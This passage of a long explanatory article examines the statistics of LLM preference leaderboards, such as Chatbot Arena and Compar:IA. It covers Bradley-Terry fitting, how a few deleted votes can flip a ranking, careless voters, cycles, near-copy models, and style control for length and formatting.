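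Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last with users of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Groups in this analysis could be as small as 50 votes, so an individual rank like this one may be partly due to chance. Moondra and colleagues also report that 72 percent of decisive votes cancel against an opposing vote on the same pair of models. This figure may overstate how much voters' tastes conflict, because a 64 to 36 split cancels 72 percent of votes even if all voters have the same tastes.

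### When one overall judgment is enough

Many users do want a single overall judgment. Someone choosing a model to write everyday letters has to pick one, so they would have to combine separate scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness anyway. Experts may also weigh the criteria better than a fixed formula could. A doctor can often tell whether a missing detail is trivial or could be fatal, while a formula would give completeness the same weight in both cases.

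The weights matter less when ratings on the different criteria tend to agree. If one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on some, any positive weights favour it. Suppose answer A on fasting had included the same warning as answer B and had also received +1 for harmlessness. It would win whatever the weights, and with equal weights it would get 95 percent of the votes. Real ratings often follow this pattern. Elhassan and colleagues found that MOOVE answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also tended to get lower ratings on all the other criteria. People who vote for the answer that seems better overall will therefore often choose the safer one.

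A single vote also works well when mistakes are minor and easy to undo. A clumsy cover letter takes a few minutes to fix, so a model that writes 95 better letters and 5 worse ones is probably the right choice.

Pairwise votes don't show whether an answer could cause severe or permanent harm, even when the voters are experts. A doctor can correctly vote against a dangerous answer, but that vote counts no more than a vote against a clumsy sentence. Recording a separate safety rating, or setting a minimum standard, would preserve the doctor's judgment that the answer was dangerous.

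Overall votes are also unreliable when a quality that people like makes an answer more harmful. When someone asks for help making a weapon, clearer and more complete instructions are more dangerous. In counselling, a person who wants to stop taking medication may prefer an answer that supports the decision over one that questions it, and may vote before the effects of stopping appear.

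## How stable and how consistent the scores are

Even if an overall preference is the right thing to measure, the scores can be misleading. There may be too few votes to separate two models, or the Bradley-Terry formula may not describe how people vote. Collecting more votes solves only the first problem.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Confidence intervals cover only random variation in the sample of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to put a different model first.

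Trying every combination is hopeless, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs and far more groups of three or four. Their method takes a shortcut:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. For the top two models, estimate how much the gap between them would change if a given vote counted slightly less. This is the vote's influence, and the software calculates it for every vote in the dataset, including votes on other models.
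3. Delete the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again to the remaining votes, this time exactly, and check whether the order has changed.

The exact refit confirms every reported reversal. The shortcut can miss others, so a ranking that passes the test may still be fragile.

Surprising results have the most influence. A loss lowers a model's score roughly in proportion to the model's fitted chance of winning. Deleting a loss where that chance was 90 percent therefore raises the score about nine times as much as deleting one where it was 10 percent.

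In an older Chatbot Arena dataset, removing just two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of a later version, GPT-4-0125-preview, which had led narrowly. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. GPT-5.1, a newer model, rated both votes as untypical of what users prefer.

| Dataset | Who judged | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of all votes or games |
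|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Site users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions that researchers wrote to separate models on skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that its ranking is sturdier than Chatbot Arena's because its questions were carefully written and its judges are experts. The judges probably matter less than the questions, since the MT-bench ranking was also fairly sturdy with a language model as the judge, and the Chatbot Arena ranking was fragile with both human and language model judges. MT-bench also covers only six models,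 so a much larger share of its votes involves the top two.

The basketball result shows that rankings can be fragile even when they don't rely on subjective votes. Nobody disputes who won an NBA game, but deleting 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top-ranked team.

### Were the leaders simply tied?

Any ranking is easy to upset when the top two models are almost level. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly from battles against rivals of about its own strength. Deleting one loss in a battle it had a 90 percent chance of winning raises its score by about an eighth of a point, so two such deletions can close a gap of only a quarter of a point. The margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points, so the intervals already showed that the votes could not separate two models so close together.

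Random deletions also affect the rankings much less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed a random 0.1 percent, it stayed first in 97 percent of trials. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials with a random 1 percent removed.

Expressing the deletions as a share of all votes makes the result sound more alarming than it is. In the week to 15 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, which IT之家 treated as a tie for first place. If we ignore the site's weighting of pairs, deleting about 50 of Carbon's wins would have closed that gap. Those 50 wins are 1.2 percent of the 4,273 votes in Carbon's battles but only about 0.0005 percent of the 9.2 million votes in the whole ranking, most of which have almost no bearing on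 which of these two models is ahead.

Huang and colleagues answer that intervals don't solve the problem. They repeated the test using each model's best possible rank, which takes the intervals into account and lets several models share first place. Deleting 29 of the 57,477 votes (0.05 percent) added another model to those sharing first place. But this is a mild change, because it only requires an overlap between two intervals that were already close.

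*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the lower model's interval must end up entirely above that of the model it overtakes. Across the paper's datasets, this took about 13 times as many vote changes on average as reversing only the order of the scores. Several rankings still failed the test with changes to no more than 5 percent of the votes.

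They also changed the Chatbot Arena leader by reversing 3 votes or adding 9. Their search found a way to do it by deleting 5 votes, while the earlier search found a way with 2. Both searches are approximate, so each count is only an upper limit on the number of deletions needed.

These tests are a good reason not to choose a model for a lead of a few points, but they don't cast doubt on whether a model 200 points ahead wins more votes. For a model with 5,000 votes, closing the 200-point gap would require deleting more than a thousand votes.

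### Careless votes

Deleting votes assumes that the remaining ones are sincere. Some people vote dishonestly to promote a model. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), this manipulation threatens any ranking that relies on the Bradley-Terry model, however fairly its organisers run it. Other voters don't read the responses closely, perhaps because they came for free access to the models.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones to simulate users who vote at random. Of the three models they followed, with 10 percent of votes random, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. The three models together appeared in less than 10 percent of the battles, so their ranks were already imprecise.

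Random votes should mainly shrink the gaps between scores. If one vote in ten is a coin toss, a model that would win 76 percent of careful votes wins about 73 percent overall, and its lead shrinks from 200 points to about 176. If careless voters are equally common for every pair of models, they don't favour any particular model, and with enough votes the ranking should still be correct. With few votes, models with similar scores in the middle of the table can easily swap places.

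Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, and judged qualities such as reasoning, organisation and writing style separately. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed every vote against the majority would therefore remove many thoughtful votes.

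Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's ranking of the models with other people's, since people tend to agree more about models than about single answers. This would work for frequent voters, but Chatbot Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each on average, far too few to show a person's ranking. Nobody knows what share of votes is careless, and Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate it.

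### When one score per model can't fit

Suppose people cast 100 votes on each pair of three models, A, B and C. They prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and B to C by the same margin, but split evenly between A and C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce all three results, because the first two imply that A should beat C 69 percent of the time.

The Bradley-Terry fit instead matches each model's total wins, which are 110 for A, 100 for B and 90 for C. It puts A 23 points above B, and B 23 points above C.

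| Comparison | Actual votes | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 53% |
| B over C | 60% | 53% |
| A over C | 50% | 57% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more votes make them look more reliable. With 100 votes per pair, the gap between A and B is 23 points with a margin of error of about 55, which is too large for the gap to be reliable. With 10,000 votes per pair and the same percentages, the margin falls to about 5.5, but the gap is still 23 points, while the direct votes between A and B correspond to a gap of 70.

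If people also preferred C to A by 60 to 40, the votes would form a cycle. Every model would have 100 wins, and the fit would give all three the same score. Cycles can occur even when every voter has a consistent ranking. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles by assumption. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, studies the mildest form of this assumption, which is that if A wins at least half its comparisons with B, and B at least half with C, then A wins at least half with C. The usual tests assume this holds and look for evidence against it, but they may find none simply because there are too few votes. Toyoda's test instead assumes that it does not hold and checks whether the votes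 give enough evidence to reject that. The test needs the same number of votes on every pair, so it would have to be extended for use on Chatbot Arena, where many pairs have never been compared.

Other models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses one, the General Preference Model, which represents each answer with several numbers instead of one and calculates a separate score for each pair. Bakshi and colleagues found that models of this kind predicted unseen results in Chatbot Arena's votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry scores did, so cycles are probably not the main problem in practice.

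### Why near-copies break the rule

Bakshi and colleagues found a clearer failure among models that closely resemble each other. They analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and sorted the pairs by relationship before looking at the results. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

The multiplier k, which scales the score gap between two models, is fixed at 1 for unrelated models. For two versions of the same model, k was 1.37 (95 percent interval 1.20 to 1.76), which turns a predicted win rate of 70 percent into 76 percent. It was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. As an example of a size difference, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

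In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu criticized an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed the year before. Luce's axiom holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. When only two options are compared at a time, the corresponding rule is that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. Any system that gives each option a single score has to obey this rule.

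Debreu's example involved two recordings of the same piece of music. Suppose half of listeners choose a different piece over each recording. The Bradley-Terry model must then give the two recordings equal scores, which predicts an even split between them. But if one recording has slightly clearer sound, almost everyone who hears both may choose it. That small advantage hardly matters when the recording is compared with the different piece, because that choice depends mostly on taste.

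Two versions of a language model share much of their tone, layout and knowledge, so a corrected mistake can decide the vote between them. When the newer version is compared with an unrelated model, many other differences also affect the vote. Each answer's appeal can be modeled as its model's score plus random variation. When two answers share part of that variation, the shared part cancels out, leaving less to obscure the gap between the scores. If answers from unrelated models share none, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the random variation in the two versions' answers.

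The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. The multipliers above exclude ties, which are more common between related models. Two versions of the same model tied in 44 percent of votes, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. If ties count as half-wins, as in the ordinary Chatbot Arena ranking, the multiplier for versions of the same model falls to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but the estimates were less precise.

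Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the main ranking. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places, because about 89 percent of votes were between unrelated models. In the 2025 data, a correction based on answer similarity moved some scores by up to 21 points. A shift that large could matter in a ranking as close as the one from November 2026, where five of the top eight models, all from Anthropic, were within 6 points of each other.

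Chatbot Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test Luce's axiom itself. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models choose from menus of two or three answers. When the third answer came from a near-copy of the model behind one of the other answers, it took votes mostly from that answer. The odds of choosing the remaining answer over that one were about 10 percent higher than when the third answer came from an unrelated model. When they compared choices within the same prompt, the average effect was smaller and could have been zero, so part of the 10 percent increase may arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

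Comparing a model directly with its newer version is a better way to decide whether to replace it than relying on votes between each of them and other models. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were used.

### Different algorithms, different rankings

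The choice of algorithm also affects the ranking. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to the same 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models: Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method uses a random walk that usually moves from one model to another by following the winner of a random battle, and it ranks the models by how much time the walk spends on each.

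The Elo and Bradley-Terry rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order, but Bradley-Terry's correlation with each of the other two methods was only 0.81. On a second dataset, in which 11 models had all played about the same number of matches, Bradley-Terry's correlations with the other three methods were between 0.95 and 0.99. The methods all come close to ranking by the share of matches won when every model faces a similar set of opponents. They differ in how they handle imbalanced data such as Chatbot Arena's, where some models have thirty times as many matches as others.

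No ranking method did best on every test. Daynauth and colleagues looked at groups of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. Bradley-Terry kept that order most often, in 77 percent of cases on the Chatbot Arena data, compared with 68 percent for Elo. Elo was better at predicting votes the researchers had held back, with an accuracy score of 0.90 against 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But they advised against Elo because its rankings stayed unstable even when averaged over more than 1,000 random orderings of the votes. They recommended Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others.

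### Choosing what to measure first

This disagreement arises partly because the methods define strength differently. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) propose a method called DMLRank, which involves first choosing a definition of strength and then estimating strength under that definition without assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula is true.

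The analyst might choose the Borda score, which is a model's average win rate, or the Bradley-Terry scores that come closest to the actual win rates, even if no scores match them exactly. A third option is rank centrality, which works much like the Markov chain above.

A machine-learning program then predicts how people would vote, including ties, on each pair of models for each prompt. The analyst converts these predictions into scores and uses the real votes to correct them. Each correction depends on the difference between the actual vote and the prediction, and on how much that pair affects the score. A vote on a pair that the site rarely shows counts for more, to make up for votes that people never cast.

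For the three models above, the Borda scores would be 55 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 45 percent for C. These averages are correct whether or not the Bradley-Terry formula holds. They don't remove the inconsistency, and someone who wants to know how often A beats B still has to look at the direct votes. But their meaning is clear, and they don't depend on which opponents a model met most often.

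The correction matters most for the margins of error. In tests on artificial data with 1,000 examples, 95 percent intervals for Borda scores contained the true values 94 percent of the time with the correction and 17 percent without it. In simulations by Frauen and colleagues, a method based on the Bradley-Terry formula was more accurate than a more flexible one when the votes followed the formula exactly, but less accurate when they didn't.

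On real Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 models, all three definitions gave rankings broadly similar to the site's early ranking, so the new method gives little reason to think the order is badly wrong. The method can't make up for comparisons the site never ran, because its guarantees require every pair of models to have some chance of selection. Its estimates also become unstable when that chance is very small.

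### When some judges are more reliable than others

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit treats all judges as equally good at telling answers apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge a separate multiplier, γ:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γ_k × (s_i − s_j)

The method was developed for model judges, whose multipliers varied widely. In one panel of eight, they ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. If two models' scores differ by 0.3, the judge with the highest multiplier would choose the better model about 74 percent of the time, and the judge with the lowest about 50.3 percent. The fit estimates the multipliers along with the scores, and votes from judges with low multipliers have little effect on the result.

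In simulations, ignoring these differences made the ranking worse, and more data could not correct the problem. As the number of comparisons grew, the ordinary fit's intervals narrowed around biased scores, so they contained the true scores less and less often.

Xu and colleagues also had ten model judges compare answers from Chatbot Arena. Taking the judges' reliability into account moved GPT-4 from third place to first and raised the ranking's correlation with the human-vote ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. However, GPT-4 scored only 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725, with almost identical intervals, so its first place is no firmer than the first places that Huang and colleagues overturned.

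The multiplier has a more serious drawback for medical or legal questions. As Xu and colleagues point out, it measures how sharply a judge separates models along the fitted ranking and does not measure whether the judge is correct. Suppose most of a panel prefers confident answers, and one pharmacist votes against those that recommend ibuprofen to patients on warfarin. The pharmacist's votes would often contradict the panel's ranking, so the method might treat the pharmacist as unreliable and give those votes less weight.

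With ten times as many votes on both models, the margin of error for Gemini 4 Carbon would fall from 10 points to about 3, and the site could probably establish whether its users prefer Carbon to Argon. But no number of votes on everyday requests would show which model gives safer advice about warfarin; that would require people who know the drug to judge answers about it.

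## How length and formatting affect votes, and the attempt to correct for it

Voters usually choose the longer answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people at a conference and online compared the answers without seeing the chatbots' names. In the first round, the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. It won 57 percent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

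Votes on SEAL Showdown, which occasionally interrupts people's ordinary chats to ask them to compare two answers, follow a similar pattern. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that a model won 20 percent of the time when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival's, and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. A token is a word or part of a word, and 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words.

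Better models may also write longer answers, so these figures don't show that people like length for its own sake. In RSI Arena, the three lowest-rated chatbots often gave very short answers, and the last-place one wrote fewer than 150 characters about a fifth of the time. Separating the effect of length from that of model strength requires a regression that includes both.

### Adding style to the regression

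In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. It introduced style control, which gives length and formatting their own terms in the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ_length × z_length + γ_lists × z_lists + γ_headers × z_headers + γ_bold × z_bold

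Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's. The calculation starts with the relative difference:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

On this measure, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The software then rescales these differences so that a z of 1 means one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers on the site.

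The γ terms are the style coefficients. The length coefficient depends on whether models do better than usual in battles where their answers are longer than usual compared with their rivals'. A model that always writes long answers and always wins doesn't make this coefficient large, because the model's own score can account for the wins.

| Feature | All four features included | Formatting only | Length only |
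|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Being one standard deviation longer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by exp(0.249), or 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would win about 56 percent of the time, as if its model were rated 43 points higher. Having one standard deviation more lists has the same effect as only about 5 points. If the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples, since answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

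Suppose model A beats model B 60 percent of the time, which is a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer but formatted the same way. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves A with a lead of 27.

In the overall ranking, the adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o stayed first. In LMSYS's table, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially.

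A model's adjusted rank depends on which features the adjustment controls for. Controlling for length alone put Claude 3 Opus 14th, and controlling for formatting alone put it 8th.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, extended the analysis to tone and emoji. It used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. But when the regression also included length and formatting, the tone coefficients were all below 0.05 in absolute value and the emoji coefficient was close to zero, while the length coefficient was 0.238.

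Oddly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65 percent of the time and neutral ones 54 percent of the time. LMArena's example of a very negative answer bluntly dismissed a nonsense question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of these answers may have won because they were right, so a measure of style can also pick up differences in content.

### How Chatbot Arena uses it now

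Style control has been the default view of Chatbot Arena's ranking since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The regression only subtracts the average effect of a few features that software can count, and voters still saw the longer answers and bold text. LMArena therefore overstated the correction when it relaunched the site that month and described the feature as showing people's preferences with style and formatting "filtered".

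Arena's default is different for search, where models look things up on the web before answering. In August 2025 it chose ordinary Bradley-Terry scores for that ranking because it had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

After style control, a lead of 100 points implies a 64 percent win rate only when the two answers have the same length and formatting. A model that usually writes longer answers than its rivals will win more votes than its adjusted score suggests.

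### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French

The French government's site, Compar:IA, provides evidence on more features. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations. They measured only the text the voter had seen before voting, because about 11 percent of the conversations continued afterwards. Their main analysis of formatting covered the 116 models with at least 100 votes each.

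The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when a feature increases by one standard deviation. All the estimates control for differences in strength between models.

| Feature | Each formatting feature alone | All formatting features together | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
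| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

For two equally strong models, 19 percent higher odds means winning about 54 percent of the votes instead of 50, and 11 percent higher odds means winning just under 53 percent. The last column uses 127,092 votes because some language measures were missing for the rest. On those same votes, the estimate for bold with only formatting included was 20.4 percent, so the drop to 11 percent comes from adding length and language, not from the smaller sample.

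Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. Longer answers repeat more words, but the fixed window largely corrects for this, and the measure was almost unrelated to length. The association survived when Zilinskas and colleagues left out common function words or capitalised words, which would include most names. They warn that technical terms can still raise the measure. An answer that names the right drug or statute may therefore score higher because its content is more specific.

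These effects were small for any one vote, but they changed some models' ranks substantially. Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral's mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th and mistral-small-2603 from 9th to 33rd, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The adjusted and unadjusted scores still had a correlation of 0.985, so many models must have had such similar scores that a modest change could move one past a dozen others.

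Adding length and language to the regression moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. But the extra features hardly improved predictions of individual votes. The regression predicted the winner correctly in 63.5 percent of battles with formatting alone and in 64.2 percent with all the features.

Bold text was less closely tied to votes in longer conversations. With all the features included, a one standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning when the user had sent one message, but only 3.1 percent after two or more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent. Perhaps formatting matters less once people have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. The difference could also arise because people choose whether to continue, and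 those who do may have different questions or read more closely.

The association between bold text and winning also varied by subject. In a separate analysis that included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 44 percent higher odds of winning in law, 36 percent in health, 17 percent in business and finance, and 22 percent overall. Smaller subjects had wide margins of error, so the exact order is uncertain. If the differences are real, a single correction for all subjects is too weak in law and health and too strong in business and finance.

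### Do adjusted rankings agree better with other tests?

If style control removes a bias without removing differences in quality, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely with tests that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven such tests, and the table gives the correlations.

| Test | Models in common | Unadjusted | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled |
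|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
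| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the seven results are not independent, because many of the same models appear in several tests. The results give no support to the idea that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, but they don't establish that it is a worse measure.

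These tests also do not measure everything that makes an answer good. A multiple-choice science exam does not measure how clearly an answer is laid out, even if a clear layout helps the reader. If formatting makes answers more useful, removing its effect could make a preference ranking worse without changing how well it agrees with the exam.

The public Compar:IA site also adjusts for style by default. As of 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. A prior belief that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model isn't independent evidence for the adjusted ranking, though someone who held that belief would probably find the ranking more convincing. The Epoch comparison included neither model.

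RSI Arena shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The correlation between its chatbots' scores and their progress on a set of 12 tests was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. But the adjustment removed the lead of NVIDIA's own chatbot, which was built from the same starting model as the ten others. It led the best of them by 1182 points to 1161 in the unadjusted ranking and trailed by 1094 to 1095 with style control.

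Chatbots that typically wrote longer answers still tended to score higher after the adjustment, which lowered the correlation between length and score only from 0.78 to 0.72. Either these chatbots were also better in other ways, or the adjustment removed only part of the effect of length.

### Padding or completeness

In the example of models A and B, A leads by 70 points before the adjustment and 27 after it. The 27-point lead is the fairer estimate if A's answers are longer because they repeat the question and add compliments, but the 70-point lead is fairer if they are longer because they include the maximum dose and the symptoms for which a patient should go to hospital. The votes and word counts could be identical in both cases.

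Some evidence suggests that length often reflects completeness. On Compar:IA, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3 percent among longer ones. This would happen if short answers often leave out something the user needs and long answers seldom do. It would also happen if voters like length until they get tired of reading.

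In the second round of RSI Arena, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. The median answer from the chatbot that had come last, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its score after style control rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 below. Style control adjusts for length, so the new answers were probably better in ways other than length, although too small a correction would also have raised the score.

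Shorter answers could also score well. The median answer from the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and its score stayed level with that of NVIDIA's chatbot.

Formatting can also be part of an answer's quality. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply material. Putting a warning in bold may keep a patient from missing it. But those studies tested how well people learned from teaching materials, not how they chose between two answers. Bold text can also draw attention to a mistake just as easily.

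The same doubt applies to features outside the text. On SEAL Showdown, people tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that users associate a longer wait with deeper thinking, and added loading time to its style controls. But models that reason at length before answering are slower, and in Scale's data the reasoning versions of Claude models did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. If the reasoning improved its answers, the correction removed points it had earned through better answers.

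OpenAI's o3 often returned unformatted text when Scale used it through OpenAI's API. Controlling for formatting moved it from 9th to 5th, which seems reasonable if a customer could fix the layout with one instruction. Adding controls for length and loading time moved it back to 9th.

### Why regression can't settle the question

When style features occur together, it is hard to estimate the effect of each one separately. RSI Arena used the same four style terms as Chatbot Arena in both of its rounds, which were about a week apart. Between the first round and the second, the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the coefficient for bold fell from 0.22 to −0.01. People probably didn't stop caring about bold text within a week. The samples were small and the chatbots had changed, and when longer answers also contain more bold text, small differences in the votes can move much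 of the estimated effect from one feature to the other.

The total correction can be more stable than its parts, but it may still not measure the causal effect of length and formatting on votes. LMSYS pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning will give a longer answer and may also be more likely to get it right. The regression has no variable for correctness, so it attributes some of the effect of correctness to length.

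Refusals could cause the opposite problem. They are often short, and Chatbot Arena's users tend to penalize them, so some of the apparent reward for length may really be a penalty for refusing.

A site could separate some of these explanations by showing the same answer to different voters with and without headings and bold text. Any difference in votes would have to come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending such experiments in September 2026. Length would be harder to test, because extra words usually add information. Researchers could lengthen an answer by repeating what it already contains, but that would measure only the effect of padding.

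Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. The difference between them shows how much a model's position depends on whether the ranking adjusts for style, but not which position is right. A lead that appears in both rankings is a safer basis for choosing a model than one that appears in only one.

### Errors that the voter missed

Suppose the two replies to the patient on warfarin have the same length and formatting, and the patient votes for the dangerous one, which recommends ibuprofen. Every z in the regression is zero, so style control makes no adjustment and the vote counts fully in that reply's favour.

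Style control can make the rankings worse when replies differ in length. The safe reply may be longer because it explains the risk of bleeding, but for the same number of wins, style control gives a higher score to a model whose answers were shorter than its rivals'. It therefore raises the score of a model that regularly leaves out warnings, if users don't notice, and lowers the score of a model that includes them.

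A chatbot's style-adjusted score can also improve while its behaviour becomes less safe. Between the two rounds of RSI Arena, the chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points relative to NVIDIA's after style control. Over the same period, its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Voters in the first round had mostly asked for things like analysis, explanations, facts, advice and mathematics. Votes on such questions give little evidence of how a chatbot responds to someone who wants to do harm, whichever style terms the regression includes.

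## Whether voters notice errors or reward confidence

Style control can't correct for errors that voters miss, so it matters how often they miss them. Anyone can tell within seconds whether an answer sounds confident, but checking its claims takes longer and often requires knowledge the voter lacks. The Berkeley students who re-judged Chatbot Arena battles needed several minutes for each one, and many of the site's users ask a question because they don't know the answer.

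### Missed errors and outweighed errors

A wrong answer can win because the voter misses the error, or because the voter sees it and likes the answer better anyway. If n is the chance that a voter notices the error, then

P(wrong answer wins) = n × P(it wins if noticed) + (1 − n) × P(it wins if missed)

Suppose a well-written answer with a serious mistake wins 60 percent of votes from people who miss the mistake and 10 percent from people who notice it. If one voter in five notices it, the answer wins 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 50 percent of the votes. It would also win 50 percent if every voter noticed the mistake and half of them thought the rest of the answer made up for it.

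The vote counts are the same whether voters miss an error or notice it and discount it. More time or a fact-checking tool would help only the voters who miss errors. To learn about the errors that voters discount, a site's operators would have to ask about accuracy separately.

### Agreement with people who check

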